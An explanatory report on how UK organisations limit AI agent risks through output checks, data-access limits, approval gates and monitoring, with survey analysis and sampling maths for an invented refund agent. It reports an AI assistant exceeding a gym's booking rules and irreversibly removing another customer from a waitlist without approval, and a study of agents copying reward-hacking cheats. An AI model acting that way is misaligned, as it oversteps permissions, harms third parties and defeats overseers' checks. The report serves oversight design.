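# How UK organisations limit the risks of AI agents: checking outputs, restricting data access and monitoring

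## What an AI agent does in an organisation and where it can be controlled

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, found organisations already using agents for research, coding, data entry and customer service. Organisations mostly describe three ways of limiting the damage an agent can do: people check its results, the agent gets restricted access to sensitive data, and staff test and monitor its behaviour. How much each control can achieve depends on how the agent works and when in its work the control takes effect.

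Ordinary software follows a sequence set by a programmer. The UK Government's *AI Insights* explainer on agentic AI, updated in December 2025, uses an online shop to show how an agent differs. A conventional program always creates the order, adds the items, takes payment and sends the order for distribution, in that sequence. An agent in the same shop has a set of tools, each described in plain language, and its language model picks which to use and when. It might look for a better price, back-order a missing item or offer a different delivery date. Engineers could program all of these features by hand, according to the explainer, but the code becomes harder to maintain as more are added. The agent's flexibility also makes its behaviour depend on wording. A vague tool description can lead the model to choose the wrong tool, and two similar requests may lead to different steps.

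People use the word "agent" loosely. Jisc's *An agentic AI primer* (2026), written for UK education, warns that it is sometimes more a marketing term than a technical one, and the ICO has seen it applied to chatbots with no tools. The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators (for competition, financial services, data protection and communications), says in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that searching the web does not make a system an agent. An agent uses what it finds to carry out a task with several steps. This difference matters for control because a chatbot without tools can mislead a customer but cannot move the customer's money.

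### The agent cycle

Organisations explain how agents work in almost the same way, though their terms differ. Jisc refers to a "Think-Act-Observe" cycle, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency refers to perceiving, reasoning and acting. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs to check in with a person.

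Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that settles refund requests. The retailer, the agent and all their figures are invented, but the job is plausible. The DRCF imagines a retail assistant that can start refunds within preset policy and spending limits. The ICO reports that agents may already search several customer systems to check whether a complaint is valid, and that refunds are a possible next task.

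A customer writes to a retailer to say that her kettle arrived broken. The AI agent's goal is to settle her request under the retailer's policy. It reads her message, looks up the order, asks her for a photograph, compares the case with the policy, tells the payment system to refund £35, receives confirmation of the payment and emails her about the refund. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. If she had reported a missing parcel, the agent might have checked the courier's records instead, or handed the case to a member of staff.

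An agent uses each result to choose its next step, so an early mistake affects the steps that follow. If it opens the wrong order at the start, it will carry out the later steps on that order, however well it does them. Language models also produce false statements that sound confident, as the ICO points out, and an agent can make a payment based on one.

The refund agent would be an "operator", the middle of the DRCF's five levels of autonomy. An operator handles a limited workflow from start to finish once someone has authorised it, deals with routine exceptions and reports back. In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at this level or the one below, "assistants", which propose the next step and leave a person to carry it out.

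### Actions, outputs and what can be undone

An action is one step that an agent takes through a tool, such as reading a record, sending a message or making a payment. An output is the finished result that it hands over. For example, an agent handling a refund for a kettle may take several actions to produce one output, the settled refund.

Someone who checks the output sees a correct refund of £35 for a broken kettle. Suppose that, while processing the refund, the agent opened the record of another customer with the same surname and copied her address into the email. The refund would still be correct, and nothing in the output would reveal the harmful action. Someone could find it by checking the trace, the stored record of everything the agent read, decided and did.

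Actions also differ in whether they can be reversed. The retailer can correct a case note in seconds and may be able to recover a refund sent to the wrong person, but it cannot unsend an email. A real case from August 2026 shows that an agent can deliver the result a user wanted while taking an irreversible step that the result does not reveal. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

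Such actions appear rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a system running on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This offers a retailer limited reassurance, because nearly half the calls were for software engineering and at most a few per cent were for customer service. The study also assessed each call in isolation, without considering the combined effect of a series of calls. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does at the end of every case.

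In May, the Australian Signals Directorate had already published general advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. It asks organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent with access to payments and customer records arguably exceeds that limit already, which suggests that businesses want to use agents for riskier work than the advice allows.

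### Where a control can act

The UK Government (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, asks public bodies to have people validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. Where people cannot review outputs in real time, as with a chatbot's answers, it asks for human control at other stages. An agent's work can be controlled at six points, and a control at each point misses a particular kind of problem.

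| When the control acts | What the retailer might do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Run the agent on old requests with known answers | Anticipate requests unlike the old ones |
| On access | Let the agent open only the order in question | Stop a wrong refund on the right order |
| Before an action | Make the agent wait for permission to pay large sums | Catch harm in actions that need no permission |
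| During the run | Watch the agent and halt it if it behaves oddly | Undo what it did before the halt |
| On the output | Have a person check the settled refund | Reveal a leak that left the refund correct |
| After the event | Audit traces, recover money, tell affected customers | Prevent the first harm |

Controls before release add little work per case, because the organisation carries them out once rather than 10,000 times a month. The UK Government's *AI Insights* guidance on integrated agents, updated in March 2026, covers agents that staff configure for themselves in office software. It calls for validation before the agent accesses live data, written approval from a manager, and an inventory entry describing what the agent does. It also warns that a change in the system behind an agent can change the agent's behaviour, so an approval can become out of date even if nobody in the office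 has changed anything.

Limits on an agent's access apply in every case without requiring anyone's attention. An agent without access to other customers' records cannot paste them into an email, however badly it reasons. The DRCF compares these limits to the tiers of access employers already set for staff.

An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. The DRCF suggests that one could be placed where a system needs payment details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide which actions need approval. The kettle case shows why, since an agent that has opened the wrong order does not detect the error and so would not ask for approval.

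Once an agent is running, an organisation controls it by monitoring it and being able to stop it. The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this followed several incidents of unsanctioned or unintended activity by AI models. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. This is difficult because agents can work faster than people can follow, as the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges, and an agent can issue a refund in moments.

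The same guidance calls outputs "some of the few concrete data points available for monitoring behaviour" and recommends confirming their critical parts against more than one source, which for a refund might mean the order system and the payment record. A report can be held until somebody has read it, but a refund takes effect as soon as the agent makes the payment. Checking the refund can prevent a loss if the retailer holds the money until a person has looked, which in effect makes the check an approval gate on the agent's last action. Once the money has gone, the check can only find the loss.

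After the event, the organisation can only repair the damage and learn from it, and both depend on records. The UK Government's explainer recommends logging every function call and change of state as standard practice for any agentic system. Without such a log, the retailer may know that a customer's address leaked but be unable to find out how.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the writing on oversight classifies these arrangements by the person's role. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the clearest version. A human in the loop approves sensitive actions, such as payments, before they happen. A human on the loop supervises in real time and can pause or override the system. With a human out of the loop, the agent runs alone, and people audit it periodically or sample its actions afterwards. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, similarly distinguishes a pilot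 who authorises each stage of an attack from a supervisor who monitors the system and can intervene.

Business surveys use the term "human-in-the-loop" differently. In KPMG's *Making AI scale across the enterprise* (2026), which reports on UK firms, it means that a person validates outputs but does not oversee each action or decision. The firm's American survey, KPMG (2026), uses the same wording. A retailer whose staff check a sample of yesterday's refunds could therefore tell KPMG that it keeps a human in the loop, although under the Australian scheme that person would be out of the loop.

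Official bodies also use these terms inconsistently. The Digital Transformation Agency's glossary defines "out of the loop" as operation without human interaction, which leaves no obvious room for the audits the agency lists under that label elsewhere. The DRCF uses "human in the loop" for a person keeping the final say over important choices, while the Australian Signals Directorate uses it to cover supervision, approval and review. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", but treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. A customer or regulator therefore learns rather little from being told that a human is in the loop until they know what the person sees and whether the action has already happened by then.

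### What it costs to check everything

The invented retailer's agent handles 10,000 requests a month. It settles 200 of them wrongly, at an average loss of £40, so wrong refunds cost £8,000 a month. In 10 further cases it exposes another customer's data. Checking a case takes a member of staff five minutes and costs £2.

Checking every case would cost £20,000 a month, or £2 a case, and take about 833 hours, the work of roughly five full-time people. Even if they caught every wrong refund before the money left, the retailer would spend £12,000 more than it saved, because the expected loss is only 80p a case. On refunds alone, full checking would break even only if the agent got 500 cases wrong instead of 200, or if the average mistake cost £100.

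The ten data exposures have no price in the example, and there is seldom an agreed one in practice. Full checking would be worth the money only if preventing them were worth the £12,000 shortfall, or £1,200 each. A stray order number is probably worth less than that, while the new address of someone who has fled a violent partner is worth far more. The calculation also assumes that the check would prevent the exposures, but a check on the refund would miss most of them, for the reason the kettle case showed. To prevent them, a person would have to read each message before it was sent or approve the agent's actions one at a time, which would mean several approvals per case. The refund losses are too small to justify checking everything, and the data exposures need a different control.

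Firms have reached a similar view through experience. Industry respondents told the DRCF that monitoring every step of decisions involving several agents was impractical, and asked for a risk-based approach centred on outputs and outcomes. They have an interest in lighter oversight, and the retailer's figures support their view more for mistakes that cost little than for leaks. In Anthropic's data, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The researchers suggest this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Anthropic, which sells models that agents run on, argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

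The DRCF warns of "consent fatigue", in which people tire of reading requests for permission and begin to agree automatically. A retailer whose checkers did this would still be paying the £20,000 cost of checking. It would prefer to spend £2 on a check only where the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the loss, comes to more than £2. For a £40 loss, the chance of a mistake would have to be more than one in 20, and for a £400 loss, more than one in 200.

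## What UK organisations say they do

Most public information about how UK organisations control AI agents comes from surveys. Government departments and regulators ran some of them, and companies that sell AI advice or software paid for others. The surveys covered different kinds of firm and used different questions, so their percentages often cannot be compared directly.

### KPMG's figures for large firms

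The consultancy KPMG surveys senior business leaders about AI every quarter. In the survey for the first quarter of 2026, 39% of UK organisations said a person validates an agent's outputs without overseeing each action, and 37% said they do not let agents reach sensitive data without human oversight. Almost half (48%) said they treat agents as support for employees and train their staff.

These percentages add up to 124, so some organisations must have given more than one answer. KPMG's UK summary does not give the share that both validate outputs and restrict data, which could be anything from none to 37%. The overlap matters because the two controls address different mistakes. A retailer that checked refunds but let its agent open any customer's record would find some wrong payments and miss most leaks. The 37% is also hard to interpret because "human oversight" might mean that a person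 approves each request to see sensitive data, or only that a manager is responsible for the agent.

KPMG's UK figures come from just over 100 respondents. For a random sample of 100, the margin of error on 39% is 1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 100), or about ten percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between 29% and 49%. The gap between 39% and 37% is about two respondents, too few to be meaningful. This margin accounts only for chance, and the respondents were not a random sample of UK employers. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,110 senior executives from large organisations in 20 countries. In the next quarter's survey, UK companies needed annual revenue of at least US$100 million, and respondents had to be managing directors or more senior.

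KPMG also sells advice on governing AI, and offers help with it on the web page that presents the UK figures. This gives the firm a reason to ask about problems it can help solve.

KPMG's UK summary gives no figure for monitoring and evaluation, but its US survey for the same quarter does. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), 43% of US organisations said they were building controls into agents, along with clear procedures for monitoring and evaluation. On trust, 44% either wanted agents from trusted technology providers or had identified high-risk uses in which an agent may not decide alone. US organisations were more likely to have people validate outputs (57%, against 39% in the UK). The gap exceeds the UK margin of error, so it may well be real, but it does not justify applying the US figure of 43% to Britain.

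The American answers appear under a heading about managing agent risk over the next six to twelve months, so some may describe plans. However, KPMG writes in its summary that most organisations "now require" human validation. The UK figure of 39% may also include plans, because 34% of UK organisations were still exploring or piloting agents at the time. It probably includes some firms that had no working agent whose outputs they could validate.

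Results from this kind of panel can also change sharply from one quarter to the next. KPMG reported that the share of US organisations deploying agents fell from 42% to 26% in the last quarter of 2025, and said the drop did not match what it saw among leading enterprises. The figure was 54% one quarter later. A change in who answered, or in what they understood by "deploying", is a more likely explanation than companies removing and reinstalling their agents that quickly. Either change could also affect the figures on controls.

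### Later quarters and the cost of agents

KPMG's UK release for the second quarter concentrated on costs and did not update the figures on validation or data access. KPMG questioned 116 UK leaders in April and May 2026 and found that 57% had dashboards for monitoring AI costs and 61% had made cost reviews part of approving AI. A cost dashboard might reveal an agent that is stuck repeating a task, but it would not show that an agent had opened the wrong customer's record. The share of UK companies using AI in everyday work rose from 18% to 26% between the two quarters, but with samples of this size the change could be due to chance.

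*While AI scales, capabilities are tested* (Technology Magazine, 2026) reports that nearly half of business leaders worldwide told KPMG they had already scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. KPMG's UK commentary discusses usage charges, such as payment for tokens (the small units of text that suppliers bill for), but does not mention the time staff spend reviewing an agent's work. It is therefore unclear whether the cost of human checking drove any of those decisions. The invented retailer would have good reason to withdraw its agent if it had to spend £20,000 a month on checks.

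The Datatech Times' *KPMG* (2026) reports KPMG's third-quarter finding that 64% of UK organisations placed accountability for AI with their most senior executives, compared with 54% globally. These executives can answer for an error such as a wrong refund, but they still depend on other controls to find it.

### What financial firms told their regulators

More detailed evidence comes from finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. In total, 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which contained the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within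 a year.

The regulators also asked how much these agents could do on their own. The last column applies each level to the invented refund agent.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | How a refund agent might work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | Recommends a refund, which a member of staff pays |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Pays any refund that meets a fixed policy |
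| Act alone except where certain actions need approval | 22% | Chooses how to settle the case but waits for permission to pay large sums |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Settles every kind of request, and staff look at the results later |

A firm can appear in several rows because it may run several agents. The 2% in the last row represents about two firms.

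Nearly half of the firms had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and these agents may not need anyone's approval before they act. The low figure above therefore does not mean that people approve most of what agents do in finance. The safety of rule-based agents depends on how well somebody wrote the rules and on whether anyone checks the results.

Few financial firms use agents for the kind of work the retailer has in mind. No more than 9% used them, or planned to within the next year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The refund agent initiates payments and approves outcomes in every case it settles. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including those with plans.

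The Cloud Security Alliance, an international non-profit, found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, CIO Dive reports. The two surveys covered different firms, but their different definitions of autonomy probably explain much of the contrast with the regulators' 2%. For example, an agent that pays refunds under a fixed policy has some autonomy, but the Bank and the FCA would not put it in their highest category.

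The regulators' survey also gives the best available UK figure for monitoring. Among firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews of their systems and tests for data leakage. These answers cover AI in general, so they do not show how many firms monitor their agents. They do suggest that, even in a heavily regulated industry, many firms write a policy well before they carry out its more laborious parts.

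The Bank and the FCA presented their results as evidence about the firms that took part, not the whole industry. Firms answering their own regulator have a reason to appear careful, but exaggerating would also be risky.

### Systems bought from suppliers

Many organisations buy their AI systems, so they have to control software that somebody else built. In the same survey, suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that financial firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that mattered most to the firms, the share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

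Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances. A contract may help a retailer recover money after its supplier's agent has leaked an address, but the retailer would still have to ask the supplier for evidence or run its own tests to find out which records the agent can open.

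Over half of the firms (54%) said it was hard to apply their usual methods of managing model risk to vendors' models, and 49% had trouble overseeing systems that third parties provided or shaped. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI for 34%.

The Treasury has designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and the financial regulators were due to begin directly overseeing the resilience of their services in July 2026. Each financial firm remains responsible for checking what it buys.

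### Large firms and everyone else

KPMG's respondents work for companies that are unusual in the UK economy, as government surveys show. Interviewers commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, which weights the answers to match the business population by size and sector, reports that 16% of businesses used AI. The share was 36% among large businesses, 23% among mid-sized ones and 14% among micro businesses, the smallest group.

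Only 7% of the businesses that used AI had agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. A year later, KPMG found that 94% of the UK organisations it surveyed were using agents or planning to. Agents spread quickly between the surveys, and KPMG counted plans as well as use, but much of the difference must come from the size of the companies. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found a similar divide in McKinsey's global survey. The share of organisations scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

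The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published on 29 October 2026, repeated the survey with 3,503 interviews between January and April. The share of businesses using AI had doubled to 32%, according to *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026), a commentary by the publisher of a framework of AI controls. Of the firms using AI, 81% said that people checked its output or had some other input into it, compared with 84% a year earlier.

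Saxton treats the fall as a sign that oversight is weakening. The evidence is thin because the 2025 survey reached only about 645 businesses that had adopted AI. With a sample that size, the 84% result has a margin of sampling error of almost three percentage points, and the 2026 result has its own margin. Growth in the use of AI matters more. Businesses that used AI and did not report any such checking rose from about 2.6% of all businesses in 2025 (16% of 16%) to about 6% in 2026 (19% of 32%). Their share more than doubled even if the typical user's habits barely changed.

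The government's 81% is much higher than KPMG's 39%, but it is weak evidence of how many businesses check the work of agents. The government asked about every kind of AI, and 85% of the businesses using AI in 2025 used it for language tasks such as generating text. Somebody who asks a chatbot to draft an email will normally read the draft before sending it, which counts as checking. Nobody checks the work of an agent that settles refunds overnight unless the retailer assigns someone to do it.

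Saxton reports that under 1% of large businesses using AI in 2026 had no human input or checking, compared with 8% of medium-sized ones (50 to 249 employees). Saxton guesses that AI reaches several teams in a medium-sized firm before anyone has the authority to oversee it. Researchers also interviewed 50 of the businesses at greater length, and most of those using AI had no documented policy for it. In finance, by contrast, 94% of firms had one or had equivalent principles or standards.

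The official surveys also have gaps. DSIT's interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not know about tools that colleagues use without permission. DSIT left public administration, education and health out of its sample, so the results do not cover councils, schools or NHS hospitals.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms actively used it, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia. That is more than twice the UK government's latest figure. Survey results can change depending on which countries and firms are included and who answers, and this also applies to questions about controls.

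### Surveys paid for by vendors

Companies that sell AI software also commission surveys, and the results tend to show that organisations lack what the software provides. Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and governing AI, paid the polling company Harris to question 600 chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run a company's technology. *UK CIOs struggle to govern surge in business AI agents* (Salivio, 2026) reports that only 23% of the UK CIOs could monitor all of their organisation's agents in real time, although 92% said that agents were already part of critical workflows.

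The UK sample contained 75 people, all from organisations with revenue above roughly $500 million. The 23% therefore represents about 17 CIOs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The question was also strict, since a company that monitored 19 of its 20 agents in real time and reviewed the last one every morning would count among the 77%. Monitoring every agent in real time may not be sensible, because an agent that only summarises public documents can do little harm before somebody reads its log.

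In the same poll, 84% of UK CIOs agreed that employees were creating agents and apps faster than IT teams could govern them. This result is more useful because it concerns something the CIOs can observe. If they are right, many organisations lack a full list of their agents, and their answers about controls cover only the agents they know of.

The consultancy EY found an even larger shortfall in a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, not specific to the UK. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. EY, like KPMG, advises companies on these problems. Its findings and Dataiku's are consistent with the regulators' survey, in which only about half of firms reported ongoing monitoring,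 but the regulators' figure deserves more weight.

### What the surveys cannot show

All these surveys record what someone in an organisation said about its controls. None tested whether staff apply the controls whenever they should, or whether the controls catch mistakes when staff do.

Suppose two retailers each run the refund agent, which still gets 200 of its 10,000 monthly cases wrong. At the first, staff check 2,000 randomly chosen refunds before payment. If the staff miss nothing, they will stop about 40 wrong payments. At the second, someone checks 50 refunds the following week and will find, on average, one mistake that the retailer has already paid for. Both retailers could truthfully tell KPMG that a person validates outputs without overseeing each action, so both would count towards the 39%.

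The people who answer also often don't work directly with the agents. A managing director may honestly report that the company has a rule about sensitive data, without knowing that an engineer gave the agent access to every customer's file to get a project finished.

The surveys also do not measure whether controls reduce harm, because they do not compare how often agents leak data or pay the wrong person at firms with and without a given control. EY links its most complete set of controls to savings, but the companies reported those savings themselves, and a well-run company might have both good controls and lower costs without one causing the other.

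An organisation's own records would be better evidence. The retailer could count how many refunds its staff checked last month, how many of those they checked before payment, how many known mistakes they found, and how often the system blocked the agent from opening a record it did not need.

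## Checking outputs instead of every action

KPMG was told by 39% of UK organisations that they validate their AI agents' outputs. To do this, someone has to write down what counts as an acceptable output, choose which cases to check and review them against that standard. Staff then correct the errors and use the results to decide whether to give the agent more or less freedom. The choice of cases largely determines the cost of checking, and whether the checks prevent mistakes or mostly record how many occur.

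### Defining an acceptable output

A standard is useful if two checkers would apply it in the same way. Checkers could disagree about whether a refund "was reasonable", so the retailer might instead require that the money went to the customer who placed the order, that the amount and the evidence met the policy, and that the agent's email to her was accurate. A checker can confirm each of these against the order system, the payment record or the policy.

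Someone checking a refund issued by an agent can easily overlook the email that goes with it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sets out four tests for the integrity of an agent's work: whether its actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy accurately, whether it did what it claimed to have done, and whether the facts it reported matched the data it had retrieved. Comparing only the refund amount with the policy covers part of the first test and none of the others.

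A written standard also leaves out norms that experts follow but nobody has written down, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect breaches of them. For example, an experienced refund clerk would look more closely at a customer reporting her third broken kettle in a month, even if the policy had no rule about repeat claims.

The UK Government's guidance on integrated agents advises teams to start with "simple, measurable and predictable tasks". Output validation works best on such tasks because a checker can tell quickly whether the result is right. The checker may have to repeat part of the research to find a mistake in a research report, which would cost far more than £2 a case.

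### What a random sample can measure

In a random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. Suppose the retailer checks 400 of its 10,000 monthly requests, at a cost of £800. The agent gets 200 (2%) of the 10,000 wrong, so the sample should contain about 8 wrong refunds, and the other 192 go unchecked. If staff check the sample before the retailer pays the refunds, they save 8 × £40 = £320, less than half the cost of the checks.

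The retailer also gets an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Eight errors in 400 checks give an observed rate of 2%, but another sample from the same month might have contained 5 errors or 11. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that suits rare errors, gives a range for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of checks (400) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is about 1.0% to 3.9%, or 100 to 390 wrong refunds a month. That is precise enough to show that the agent is neither nearly perfect nor wrong one time in ten. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many checks. At the same observed rate, 1,600 checks would cost £3,200 and give a range of about 1.4% to 2.8%.

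The number of checks matters much more than the number of cases. A retailer that handles 100,000 requests a month would learn about as much from 400 checks as one that handles 10,000.

Even if a sample of outputs contains no errors, the unchecked outputs may contain many. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents an existing formula, now known as the rule of three, to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is 3 ÷ n. For 300 refunds without an error, the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

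If the true error rate were 1%, each checked refund would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a sample with no errors even less likely. The retailer can therefore say that the rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to 100 wrong refunds a month.

Smaller samples are much less reassuring. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies the rule to 100 patients who came to no harm and gets a limit of 3%. The invented refund agent, which is wrong 2% of the time, would get through 100 checks without an error about one time in eight. A manager who saw no mistakes in a short trial could easily conclude that the agent makes none.

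### Rare errors

Random samples are poor at finding the ten cases a month in which the agent exposes another customer's data. Each exposure has a 96% chance of falling outside a sample of 400, so the sample has only about a one in three chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the retailer would need about 2,600 checks, costing £5,200. Even that sample would include only two or three exposures on average and miss the rest.

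If the retailer checks 400 cases and finds no exposures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75%, or 75 exposures a month. The retailer therefore cannot tell from this sample whether its agent leaks at the rate in the example or seven times as often. This assumes that a checker would recognise an exposure, which requires reading the agent's email and knowing whose address should be in it.

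### Choosing cases by cost or by warning signs

The retailer can catch more of the costly mistakes with the same £800 if it concentrates its checks on large requests. Suppose 500 of its requests are for more than £150. The agent gets 20 of these wrong, at an average loss of £220, and gets 180 of the smaller requests wrong, at an average loss of £20. The total loss is still £8,000. Checking a large request prevents an average loss of £8.80 (4% × £220), over four times the cost of the check, compared with about 38p for a small request.

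If staff use all 400 checks on large requests, they should find 16 wrong refunds and save £3,520, eleven times as much as with the random sample. They would learn nothing about the small requests, though, so the retailer might prefer to divide its checks between the two groups.

To estimate the overall error rate from a divided sample, the retailer should weight each group's error rate by its share of all requests. With 200 checks on each group, staff should find about 8 errors among the large requests and 4 among the small ones, or 12 in 400. Reporting this as a 3% error rate would be wrong, because large requests make up half the sample but only 5% of all requests. The weighted rate is (0.05 × 4%) + (0.95 × 1.9%) = 2.0%.

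Weighting checks by refund size does not help catch data leaks, which are as likely in a £10 case as in a £300 one. To catch leaks, the retailer could give extra weight to accounts with a safety note, such as that of the customer who has fled a violent partner.

Another approach is to review only cases with warning signs, such as a refund larger than the order, an agent that opened two customers' records, or a customer who writes back the next day. If these signs flag 400 cases, including 60 of the 200 wrong refunds, reviewing them would cost £800 and could save £2,400. However, some signs appear only after the money has gone, and customers who receive too much rarely complain.

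The retailer also cannot be sure about any case without a warning sign. In the example, 140 wrong refunds remain among the 9,600 unflagged cases. If staff find only 30 errors among the flagged cases next month, the agent may have improved, or it may have begun making mistakes that don't trigger a warning sign. Checking a small random sample of unflagged cases would help staff tell which has happened.

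| Method | Cases checked | Cost | Wrong refunds found | Loss prevented | What the retailer learns about the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | £20,000 | 200 | £8,000 | The rate for all cases |
| Random sample | 400 | £800 | 8 | £320 | A range of about 1.0% to 3.9% for all cases |
| Sample of large requests only | 400 | £800 | 16 | £3,520 | An estimate for large requests |
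| Review of flagged cases | 400 | £800 | 60 | £2,400 | The rate for flagged cases |

The table assumes that staff check cases before payment and miss nothing, although real reviewers miss mistakes. The results for large and flagged cases also depend on invented figures. If the retailer's warning signs were no better than chance, reviewing flagged cases would find 8 errors, the same as the random sample. The random sample's result depends on far fewer assumptions. Random sampling measures common errors well but directly prevents few of them, because nobody checks the other 96% of cases. The table doesn't cover whether the law allows decisions with serious effects on customers to go unchecked.

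### Correcting errors and their causes

Checkers should record what went wrong and why, as well as whether the output passed. Suppose that three of the eight wrong refunds in the random sample happened because the agent had read an outdated page of the returns policy. That page may then be causing about three-eighths of the 200 wrong refunds each month, or 75 refunds costing £3,000. The retailer can replace the page and search the month's other cases for refunds that relied on it. An estimate based on three cases is rough, but replacing a page costs little. A sample that directly saves £320 can therefore repay its £800 cost if many of the errors share a cause.

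Staff also need to decide what happens to the rejected work, especially if agents can consult earlier cases. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six advanced models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when Vaid changed only its label, from accepted to rejected.

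The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a problem with no earlier submissions to read, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Refunds differ from tasks with automated tests, so these percentages may not apply to them. Even so, the retailer would be wise to remove bad cases from any history its agent can read, since marking them "rejected" might not be enough.

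### Widening or narrowing the agent's freedom

The retailer might let an agent with a good record settle larger refunds, or take that permission away after a bad month. One month's results are a weak basis for either decision. An agent whose true error rate stays at 2% will usually produce between 3 and 13 errors in a sample of 400. A manager who gave it more freedom after finding 4 errors in March and less after finding 12 in April could be reacting to chance both times.

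If the retailer combines three months of samples and finds 24 errors in 1,200 checks, the range narrows to about 1.3% to 3.0%. The calculation is valid only if the agent stayed the same throughout, so the retailer should start a new count whenever the supplier changes the model.

Agents can also be inconsistent even when nobody has changed them. Cao and colleagues gave AI models the same simulated customer service tasks four times. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 92% of the retail tasks at least once but only 58% on all four attempts. One correct response to an unusual request is therefore limited evidence that the agent would handle it correctly again.

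It makes sense to ask for more evidence before giving an agent more freedom than before restricting it. An unnecessary restriction takes up some staff time, but giving an agent too much freedom too soon can lose customers money or expose their private information. One leaked address could justify a new restriction even if the overall error rate looks fine. A good record on £20 refunds provides little evidence about £300 ones, which may involve different products and more determined fraud.

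People often give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. A retailer whose agent settles refunds overnight can't interrupt it as a programmer at a screen can, so the retailer has to rely on its samples and should decide in advance what results would justify a change.

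### Harm that leaves the output correct

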